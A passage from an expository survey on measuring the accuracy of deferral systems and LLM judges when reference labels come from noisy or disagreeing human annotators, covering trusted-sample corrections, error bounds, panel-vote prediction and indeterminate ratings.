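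The general argument for noisy labels also has empirical support. In a study of 13 methods on 35 datasets, Herde, Lührs and colleagues (2025, *crowd-hpo*) report that criteria based only on crowdworkers' labels worked well for choosing training settings. But they also cite evidence that systematic label errors can lead to poor choices.

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example, comparing programs that detect when a language model's answer is not supported by its source text. Against human-checked labels, a program that compares several answers for consistency was 75.7% accurate, and a language-model judge with three examples in its prompt was 73.8% accurate. The researchers then scored both against labels from a language-model judge, which were right about 75% of the time. The consistency program scored 74.7% and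 the judge with examples scored 93.0%. The consistency program went from about 2 points ahead to about 18 points behind because the judge with examples shared most of its errors with the labels.

### Correcting the score with a small trusted sample

A few reliable labels can replace some of these assumptions. The evaluator computes the result on the whole test set with the panel's labels, then uses the reliably labeled sample to estimate how far off that result is. In 2023, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed a general version called prediction-powered inference, which uses a model's predictions in place of the panel's labels.

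Let g be the effect of deferring a case (1, −1 or 0, as in the causal estimates described earlier), scored against the true label. Let g̃ be the same quantity scored against the panel's label. With N deferred cases that have only panel labels, and n others, chosen at random, that also have trusted labels,

estimated advantage of the expert = average of g̃ over the N cases + average of (g − g̃) over the n cases.

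Suppose the expert's accuracy on 2,000 deferred cases is 6 points higher than the model's when both are scored against the panel's labels. Another 200 deferred cases have both panel labels and trusted labels. On these, the expert matches the trusted label in 17 more cases than the model does, but matches the panel's label in only 13 more. Scoring against the panel therefore understates the expert's lead by 4 cases in 200, or 2 points, and the corrected estimate is 8 points. If deferred cases make up 30% of the test set, the system's gain over the model alone is 2.4 points.

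The variance of the estimate is approximately

Var(g̃)/N + Var(g − g̃)/n.

If the expert and the model disagree on a fifth of these cases, and the panel is wrong on a tenth of the disagreements, the standard error is about 2.2 points. It would be 3.1 points with the 200 trusted labels alone, so adding the panel's labels reduces it nearly as much as adding another 200 trusted labels would. Using the 200 trusted labels only on deferred cases where the expert and the model disagree would reduce the standard error to a little over 1 point.

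The correction can also make the estimate less precise. In the earlier example of a specialist who sees what the panel misses, g and g̃ often have opposite signs. If the specialist and the model otherwise err independently, 200 trusted labels and 1,000 panel labels together give a standard error of 4.2 points, compared with 3.0 for the trusted labels alone. Later versions of the method estimate how much weight to give the noisy labels, which here would be close to zero.

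This approach needs no assumption about shared errors, but the trusted labels must be correct and the sample must be random. Adjudicated labels can be wrong, and cases with biopsy results may not be a random sample.

### Experts who can only rule answers out

In some cases no single expert knows the right answer, but a specialist can still reject a wrong one. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness does not come from the heart without knowing what the illness is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate accuracy from these rejections.

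Each question has K options, and there is one specialist for each option. The researcher picks a specialist at random and asks whether that option is correct. A "yes" supplies an ordinary label, and a "no" rules the option out. A correct answer never matches a ruled-out option, while a wrong answer matches it with probability 1/(K − 1). If q is the share of these cases on which the answerer avoided the ruled-out option, then

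accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

With four options, an answerer who avoids the ruled-out option 95% of the time is 85% accurate. In a deferral system, the expert's accuracy minus the model's is (K − 1) times the difference between their values of q, because the constant cancels.

An answer that rules out one option is less informative than an ordinary label. To match the precision of n ordinary labels, a researcher needs n(1 + (K − 2)/A) such answers, where K is the number of options and A is the accuracy. With four options and 85% accuracy, that is about 3.4 times as many. Yin and colleagues also combine the estimates from the two kinds of answer, weighting each by its precision.

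The formula works only if the specialist is chosen at random. If a hospital sends each case to the department that seems most relevant, the ruled-out options are no longer a random selection of the wrong ones.

The method also assumes that specialists never reject the correct answer. If they do, errors they share with the model can again distort the estimate. Suppose there are four options, and on 6% of cases the specialist for the correct option wrongly rejects it. Someone who answers every case correctly gets an estimated accuracy of 94.1%. A model that gets exactly those 6% wrong also gets 94.1%, so deferring those cases to an expert who answers them all correctly would appear not to improve accuracy.

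### Bounds on the true gain

A researcher who cannot defend a precise assumption can defend a range and report every result that fits it. Obradović does this for medical tests. In one example, a reference test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and a new test agrees with it on 90% of patients, with the disagreements split evenly between the two possible kinds.

If the new test disagrees with the reference on exactly the 10% of cases that the reference gets wrong, the new test is always right. If the two agree on all of the reference's errors, the new test shares those errors and is also wrong wherever the two disagree, so it is wrong 20% of the time. The new test's sensitivity and specificity could therefore be anywhere from 80% to 100%. Assuming that the two tests' errors are independent gives an estimate of 100% for both, the top of this range.

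Obradović narrows the range with a weaker assumption, that the new test is also wrong in at least half of the cases where the reference is wrong. The upper limit then falls to 90%.

He also applies such bounds to a rapid COVID-19 test that appeared to miss 15.4% of infections when scored against laboratory PCR tests. He assumes that PCR detects 90% of infections and gives no false positives, and that the rapid test tends to miss the same infections as PCR because both use swabs from the same place. Under these assumptions, he estimates that the rapid test misses between 20% and 23.9% of infections, rather than the published 15.4%.

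Xu and colleagues put an upper limit on the annotators' average accuracy without needing to know how accurate the reference is. If one annotator being right doesn't make another less likely to be right, the rate at which the two agree is at least the product of their accuracies. The annotators' average accuracy is then at most the square root of their average agreement, counting each annotator's agreement with themselves as 100%. For the three annotators with shared errors at the start of this section, the limit is 90%, which is correct but well above their true average of 72%. Dawid and Skene's assumptions would give a single figure of 82%, which is too high.

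On a set of sentence pairs with five annotators each, this limit is 90.4%. One language model agrees with the annotators' combined label 91.9% of the time, which is a lower limit on its accuracy under the condition described earlier. If both assumptions hold, deferring every case to an average annotator would lower accuracy by at least 1.5 points. Xu and colleagues recommend checking the assumptions on a small set of cases with known answers. Both assumptions held when they did this with pictures in which people had to find the most common colour or shape.

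For deferral on a two-label task, the bounds follow from the formula for the measured gain. On the deferred cases,

true advantage of the expert = measured advantage − 2(c_expert − c_model),

where c is the shared error rate, as before. If the reference is wrong on a share r of these cases, each c lies between 0 and r, so the true advantage is within 2r of the measured one. If the expert and the model each share at least half of the reference's errors, each c lies between r/2 and r, and the range shrinks to within r.

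The table applies this to the expert's measured advantage of 20.9 points on the deferred NIH chest X-rays, assuming the reference labels are wrong on at most 10% of those images.

| Assumption about shared errors | True advantage of the expert |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9 to 40.9 points |
| Expert and model each share at least half of the reference's errors | 10.9 to 30.9 points |
| The same, and the expert shares at least as many as the model | 10.9 to 20.9 points |

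The last assumption is reasonable if the expert sat on the panel, as seems likely here, although a model trained on the panel's labels could also share most of the panel's errors. The limit of 10% is harder to defend, because the deferred images are probably the hardest and separate panels often disagree about airspace opacity. If the expert and the model each share at least half of the reference's errors, r would have to reach 20.9% for the range to include zero, twice the value needed with no assumption. Sampling error widens all of these ranges, because they come from only about 175 deferred images.

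## Tasks in which agreement with annotators is the goal

The methods in the previous section treat annotators' votes as evidence about something else, such as the type of tissue on a slide. Sometimes, though, the annotators' judgments are themselves what the system should predict. If a forum wants to predict whether its members would find a post insulting, no separate test could show that the members' answers are wrong, so a system succeeds if it predicts those answers well.

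### Predicting how a panel would vote

Agreement can be a sensible target even in medicine. *Bayesian Inference for Correlated Human Experts and Classifiers* (Kelly, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that would like all five of its radiologists to label every X-ray and would treat their majority vote as the truth. Asking all five every time costs too much, so the hospital runs a classifier first and then asks only as many radiologists as it needs to predict the vote.

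In their statistical model, each radiologist has hidden probabilities for each X-ray, say 70% abnormal and 30% normal, and votes at random according to them. The model converts these probabilities and the classifier's to log-odds and assumes that they all follow a joint normal distribution. The correlations in that distribution capture who tends to agree with whom, so one radiologist's vote also carries information about the others' votes. The system learns the correlations from earlier X-rays and handles each new one as follows:

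1. The classifier gives its probabilities for the X-ray.
2. The system simulates many sets of hidden probabilities that fit the classifier's output, and draws a vote for each radiologist who has not answered yet.
3. It finds the winning label in each simulation, giving more weight to simulations that make the votes already received more probable. A label's weighted share of wins is its estimated probability of winning the real vote.
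4. If the leading label's chance of losing is below a set limit, such as 1%, the system outputs that label and stops.
5. Otherwise, it estimates how uncertain the result would remain, on average, after each remaining radiologist's vote. It asks the one whose vote would leave the least uncertainty and returns to step 2.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on the 810 NIH chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled independently, with "normal" and "abnormal" as the labels. In runs of 250 X-rays, the system predicted every majority vote correctly while asking an average of 2.55 radiologists per X-ray. An older method that they adapted for comparison needed 3.16. Simply counting votes takes at least three, because no label can have a majority of five any earlier. On Chaoyang, the system needed 1.58 of the three pathologists, compared with 1.82 for the older method and at least two for counting.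 (The paper names Chaoyang's original, unanimous test set as the source, but the accuracies of 82% to 99% that it gives for the pathologists must come from other images.)

The system also asked fewer radiologists as it gained experience. With the error limit set at 1%, the average fell from 2.56 radiologists per X-ray over the first 50 images of a run to 1.57 over the last 50, and the actual error rate stayed below the limit.

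In these tasks, an error is a failure to predict the majority vote, so several problems from earlier sections disappear. A panel member's own vote no longer biases the score, because it is part of what the system is meant to predict. The third Chaoyang pathologist, whose vote settles most disputes, really is the best one to ask. Errors that panel members share no longer matter either, because the target is the panel's vote, whether or not that vote is correct.

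Another comparison method in the paper was designed to estimate a true label. Even when given every vote, it never reached zero error, because it sometimes output one expert's label when two others agreed on a different one. That is always a mistake when predicting a majority vote, but it can be right in a diagnosis.

The hospital can therefore claim that it reproduces its panel's decisions at about half the cost. If the five radiologists' majority vote misses 5% of pneumonias, a system that predicts the vote perfectly will miss the same 5%.

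The claim also covers only these five people. Suppose 60% of all radiologists would call a certain X-ray abnormal. The majority of a random panel of five would call it normal 32% of the time. If the hospital wants to know what radiologists in general would say, the true label is the majority view of all radiologists, and measured accuracy can again differ from true accuracy. Counting a panel member's own vote toward the panel's label then inflates that member's score again.

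Kelly and colleagues also warn that when the system outputs a label without asking anyone, people may wrongly believe that an expert looked at the case. They therefore advise against applying the system directly where a decision requires a human.

### Questions without a single right answer

A patient who has an X-ray either has pneumonia or does not, but it is less clear what would make a post "really" toxic. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) explain that a question like whether a post is toxic may have several reasonable answers, because the annotator may lack context or the definition of the property may be incomplete.

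The same doubt affects natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one pair from a commonly used dataset, one sentence describes people socializing near stationary bicycles and the other describes people talking near parked motorcycles. The official label is "contradiction", but a reader who imagines a street with both could reasonably choose "neither".

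Before their work on closed deferral pipelines, Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi measured how much people differ in labelling offensive language, in *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts* (2021). They paid 170 crowdworkers to label 1,471 of the Davidson tweets, with about ten workers per tweet. Agreement among the workers was low (Krippendorff's α = 0.27). Workers matched the dataset's original labels 77% of the time on average, but individual rates ranged from about 38% to 98%.

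They then trained a deferral system that could combine the classifier's answer with the workers' votes, using learned weights. The classifier alone matched the original labels on 78% of tweets and the system on 85%. The gain was 11 points for tweets outside African-American English and 3 points for tweets in it. When the system had to pick a limited committee from the 170 workers, it needed about 60 of them to do as well as the classifier alone. (Most workers had not labelled any given tweet, so 60 workers supply roughly three votes on it.)

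Using the original labels kept workers from being scored against their own votes, but those labels are an odd reference if the goal is agreement with people. The new workers' majority vote differed from the original label on 13% of tweets, or about 190. On each of these, the majority vote of about ten people is scored as wrong because it differs from the majority vote of another group, often of only three people. The larger group's vote is better evidence of what people think.

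Some of these disagreements may also come from the wording. The new survey asked about threats, insults and profanity, and the researchers counted all of them as offensive. But many people would not call a friendly message offensive just because it contains a swear word.

### Scoring against all the votes

A majority label is the same whether the vote was 3–2 or unanimous. An alternative is to score a system against the whole distribution of votes.

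Suppose three of five annotators label a post "hate" and two label it "not hate". The model always labels such posts "hate". If the system defers, the post goes to whichever moderator is on shift, and the moderators split 60 to 40, like the annotators. The table gives three scores for each choice. The last is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. For the model it is (|1 − 0.6| + |0 − 0.4|)/2 = 0.4.

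| Score | Model answers | Moderator answers | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of matching the majority label | 100% | 60% | Keep |
| Chance of matching a randomly chosen annotator | 60% | 52% | Keep |
| Distance between the distribution of answers and the votes | 0.4 | 0 | Defer |

The score in the second row gives partial credit for agreeing with some of the annotators, but the model still scores higher because the most common answer always matches the largest share of them. (The moderator's 52% is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4.) Only the third score rewards a system for giving the minority's answer as often as the annotators do.

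A forum may not want that, since whether a post is removed would then depend on who is working that day. It could use the votes differently, for example by sending contested posts to several moderators or by adding a warning instead of removing them.

*Crowd-Calibrator* (Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024) uses the distance between two distributions to decide when a model should answer. One model, trained on majority labels, gives a probability for each label. A second component estimates how a crowd would vote on the same text, since new texts have no votes yet. If the two distributions are too far apart, the system abstains.

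For hate speech, the researchers estimated the crowd's vote by training small networks to imitate individual annotators who had each labelled more than 2,000 texts. For natural language inference, they had about 100 votes on each sentence pair, so they could train a network to predict the distribution of votes directly.

Abstaining based on distance from the crowd can reverse the usual decisions. On the 3–2 post, where 60% of annotators chose "hate", a model that gives "hate" a probability of 95% is 0.35 from the crowd, and one that gives it 65% is 0.05 away. With a limit of 0.2, the first model abstains and the second answers. Under an ordinary rule that requires 80% confidence, the first answers and the second abstains.

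But it seems strange to answer a contested question just because the model correctly predicts that it is contested. Khurana and colleagues therefore also tested versions that add the model's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty, to the distance. In the example the entropies are 0.20 and 0.65, so the totals are 0.55 for the confident model and 0.70 for the unsure one. The unsure model now abstains first, as under the ordinary rule.

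On the researchers' main hate-speech test, Crowd-Calibrator did no better than thresholding the model's confidence. Its best area under the accuracy-coverage curve was 0.929, against 0.930 for thresholding. It helped much more on natural language inference, where the area rose from 0.811 to 0.858. When required to be 90% accurate on the pairs it answered, thresholding could answer only 8% of all pairs, while the best version of Crowd-Calibrator could answer 36%. That test had only 312 pairs, however. Crowd-Calibrator also beat thresholding on three hate-speech datasets it had not trained on, but the researchers reported results for the group of annotators that worked best on each, which overstates the improvement.

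All of these accuracies still use majority labels. The distribution of votes helps decide when to abstain, but an answer of "hate" counts as fully correct even if annotators voted for that label only 3–2. As usual in selective prediction, the scores also leave out the cases where the model abstains.

The method for turning votes into a distribution also matters. For texts with few annotators, Khurana and colleagues use the softmax function, which converts a 3–2 vote into 73% and 27%. Softmax depends only on the margin, so a single vote for "hate" produces the same distribution as a 3–2 vote for "hate".

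### Language-model judges that pass cases on

Companies often use a language model to judge which of two chatbot answers is better. Such judges are usually measured against people's preferences, so agreement with annotators is an obvious target. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a system in which a cheap judge answers when its confidence is high and otherwise passes the case to a stronger one. If the strongest judge's confidence is also low, the system gives no verdict.

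One way to estimate confidence is to simulate a panel of annotators. The judge sees a few preferences from one human annotator and gives its own verdict, then repeats this with examples from other annotators. The verdicts are averaged, and confidence is high when they agree. This worked better than asking the judge how confident it was or using the probability it gave its answer, both of which overestimated agreement with people.

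The system then uses about 500 cases with known human preferences to set a confidence threshold for each judge. It starts with a very high threshold and gradually lowers it. At each step it counts the judge's disagreements with people and calculates an upper confidence limit for the true disagreement rate, and it stops before that limit exceeds the target. For example, if the target is at least 90% agreement, the limit can be at most 10%. With 16 disagreements in 200 cases, the observed rate is 8% but the 90% upper limit is about 11%, so the threshold is too low. With 10 disagreements, the limit is about 7.6% and the threshold is acceptable.

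The guarantee is that the judges will agree with people at the target rate on the cases they answer, with a probability of at least 90% over the choice of calibration cases. Jung and colleagues checked this guarantee over 1,000 random splits of each dataset.

| Task | Target agreement | Share of cases with a verdict | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing summaries | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
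| Comparing chatbot answers | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

GPT-4, the strongest judge in the experiment, agreed with people on only about 78% of the chatbot comparisons when it had to answer all of them. The models are old, but the statistical argument applies whichever models serve as judges, provided the calibration cases resemble the later ones. The guarantee also held when the calibration cases came from different chatbots than the test cases, though the judges answered slightly fewer cases.

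"People" means different things in the two rows. Each summary had several annotators, so the target was their majority, but each chatbot comparison had only one, so the target was that person's preference.

People disagree more on the cases left without a verdict. Jung and colleagues collected three to five new votes per chatbot comparison and found that the majority held an average of 90.2% of the votes on cases with a verdict and 81.5% on the rest. A person who takes over the remaining cases will therefore match the majority less often than on the cases with a verdict. For a question of taste, the person has not made a mistake by disagreeing with the majority, and recording that the two answers are about equally good may be more useful than getting a second opinion.

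A later paper, *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026), also provides statistical guarantees of agreement with people. According to its ethics statement, these guarantees are not certificates of correctness.

Other recent studies show that agreement scores depend heavily on the question annotators are asked. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), three annotators decided whether an AI agent had declined to act. They were unanimous on 91.5% of 200 responses, and the language-model judge differed from their majority on only four. A majority vote is a good reference there because the question leaves little room for interpretation.

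*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) used three annotators to assess models' reasoning about human-rights cases. The annotators barely agreed on whether the reasoning was comprehensive (α = 0.09). The LLM judges' scores correlated weakly with the annotators' average, at 0.16 to 0.33. The researchers conclude that the judges can't simply replace people, which seems right. But when annotators agree this little, their average may also be a score that none of them would defend.

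Agreement between people can be a misleading benchmark for a judge. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examines what chatbots do when users contradict them. On a four-way question about what happened to the chatbot's original claim, chance-corrected agreement was 0.52 between the judge and a person and 0.54 between two people, so by this benchmark the judge was about as good as a human annotator. But when the two people agreed, the judge matched them only 44.9% of the time. This rose to 85.2% when the question was reduced to whether the chatbot kept or dropped its claim.

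### When annotators would accept more than one answer

Most surveys make annotators choose one label even when they think two are reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues show that this can distort comparisons between judges.

Suppose ten people rate a comment. Four accept only "toxic", three accept only "not toxic", and three would accept either. If everyone must pick one label, "not toxic" wins 6–4 when the last three choose it, and "toxic" wins 7–3 when they choose that instead. All ten people's opinions are the same in both cases, and seven of them accept "toxic". A moderator who removes the comment may be scored as wrong for a decision that most of the panel finds reasonable.

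Guerdan and colleagues prove that when annotators must pick one label, we cannot, in general, infer from their choices which labels they would have accepted. They recommend asking annotators to mark every reasonable label, or adding a "maybe" option and telling annotators to use it when both answers are reasonable. The user of the system can then decide how to handle these cases. A forum for children might remove a comment if 30% of annotators accept "toxic", while a political forum might require 70%.

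In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges chosen by their agreement with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with the fuller ratings. On one toxicity dataset, the model that ranked second worst by forced choice ranked best by the fuller ratings.

That reversal depends on how many annotators who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". An earlier version of the paper explains that the toxicity dataset contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume this share. If it was 20%, Claude Sonnet 3.5, the judge that won by forced choice, matched the removal decisions based on human ratings for 68% of comments, and Mistral Small matched them for 52%. If it was 30%, the figures were 55% and 84%. Nobody can tell which judge is better for this dataset without asking people to mark every answer they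 would accept.

### Whose agreement counts

Annotators may agree with one another and still be the wrong people to ask. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compares 54 language-model judges with three annotators per item, and acknowledges in its ethics statement that the North American annotators may bring their own cultural and linguistic perspectives. Keswani and colleagues likewise note that their crowdworkers may represent neither ordinary users nor trained moderators. The choice of annotators matters most for hate speech, because the people a post targets may recognize an insult that others miss, and speakers of a dialect may recognize a joke that others mistake for abuse.

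The best reply is that a forum with an agreement target can at least choose its panel openly. It can decide whose reactions it wants to predict, recruit those people and report who they were. Adding more annotators from the wrong group doesn't help it predict those reactions.

The majority vote of a representative panel can still leave out a view that a minority consistently holds. Suppose a fifth of a forum's members belong to a group that certain posts target. They all find these posts hateful, and nobody else does. They form a majority in only about 6% of random five-person panels, so about 94% of the posts get the reference label "not hate", and a moderator from the targeted group is marked wrong on all of those. A deferral system trained on these labels learns to send such posts to someone other than that moderator.

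Scoring against the full distribution is an improvement because it records that 20% of people object. But a post on which one member in five clicked the wrong button gets the same 20%. Telling the two apart requires knowing who cast which vote. Keswani and colleagues designed their dataset with a pseudonym for each worker, which lets researchers look for patterns in how individuals vote.

Defenders of majority voting can answer that the forum has to decide what to do with each post, and that a majority vote gives every member the same say. They can also keep agreement as the target and change the voting rule. Kelly and colleagues' system can predict whether any member of a panel would choose a label, which is useful for diagnosing a rare but deadly disease. In the forum example, removing a post if anyone on a panel of five objects would catch 67% of the posts that target the minority. This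 rule would also remove more harmless posts. If each person wrongly objects to 5% of them, independently of the others, the forum would remove 23%.

### Could a unanimous panel be wrong?

Agreement with annotators is the right target when nothing could show that a unanimous panel was wrong.

A diagnosis can be wrong even when all the annotators agree on it, because a CT scan can reveal pneumonia in a patient whose X-ray all five radiologists called clear. But if the hospital claims only to predict the radiologists' vote, a CT scan can't show that the prediction was wrong.

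Whether a post passes the test depends on the claim made about it. If a forum claims that its members find the post insulting, only the reactions of more members could prove a unanimous panel wrong. If it claims that the post breaks a rule against threats, five moderators can all be mistaken, for example because none of them recognized a song lyric.
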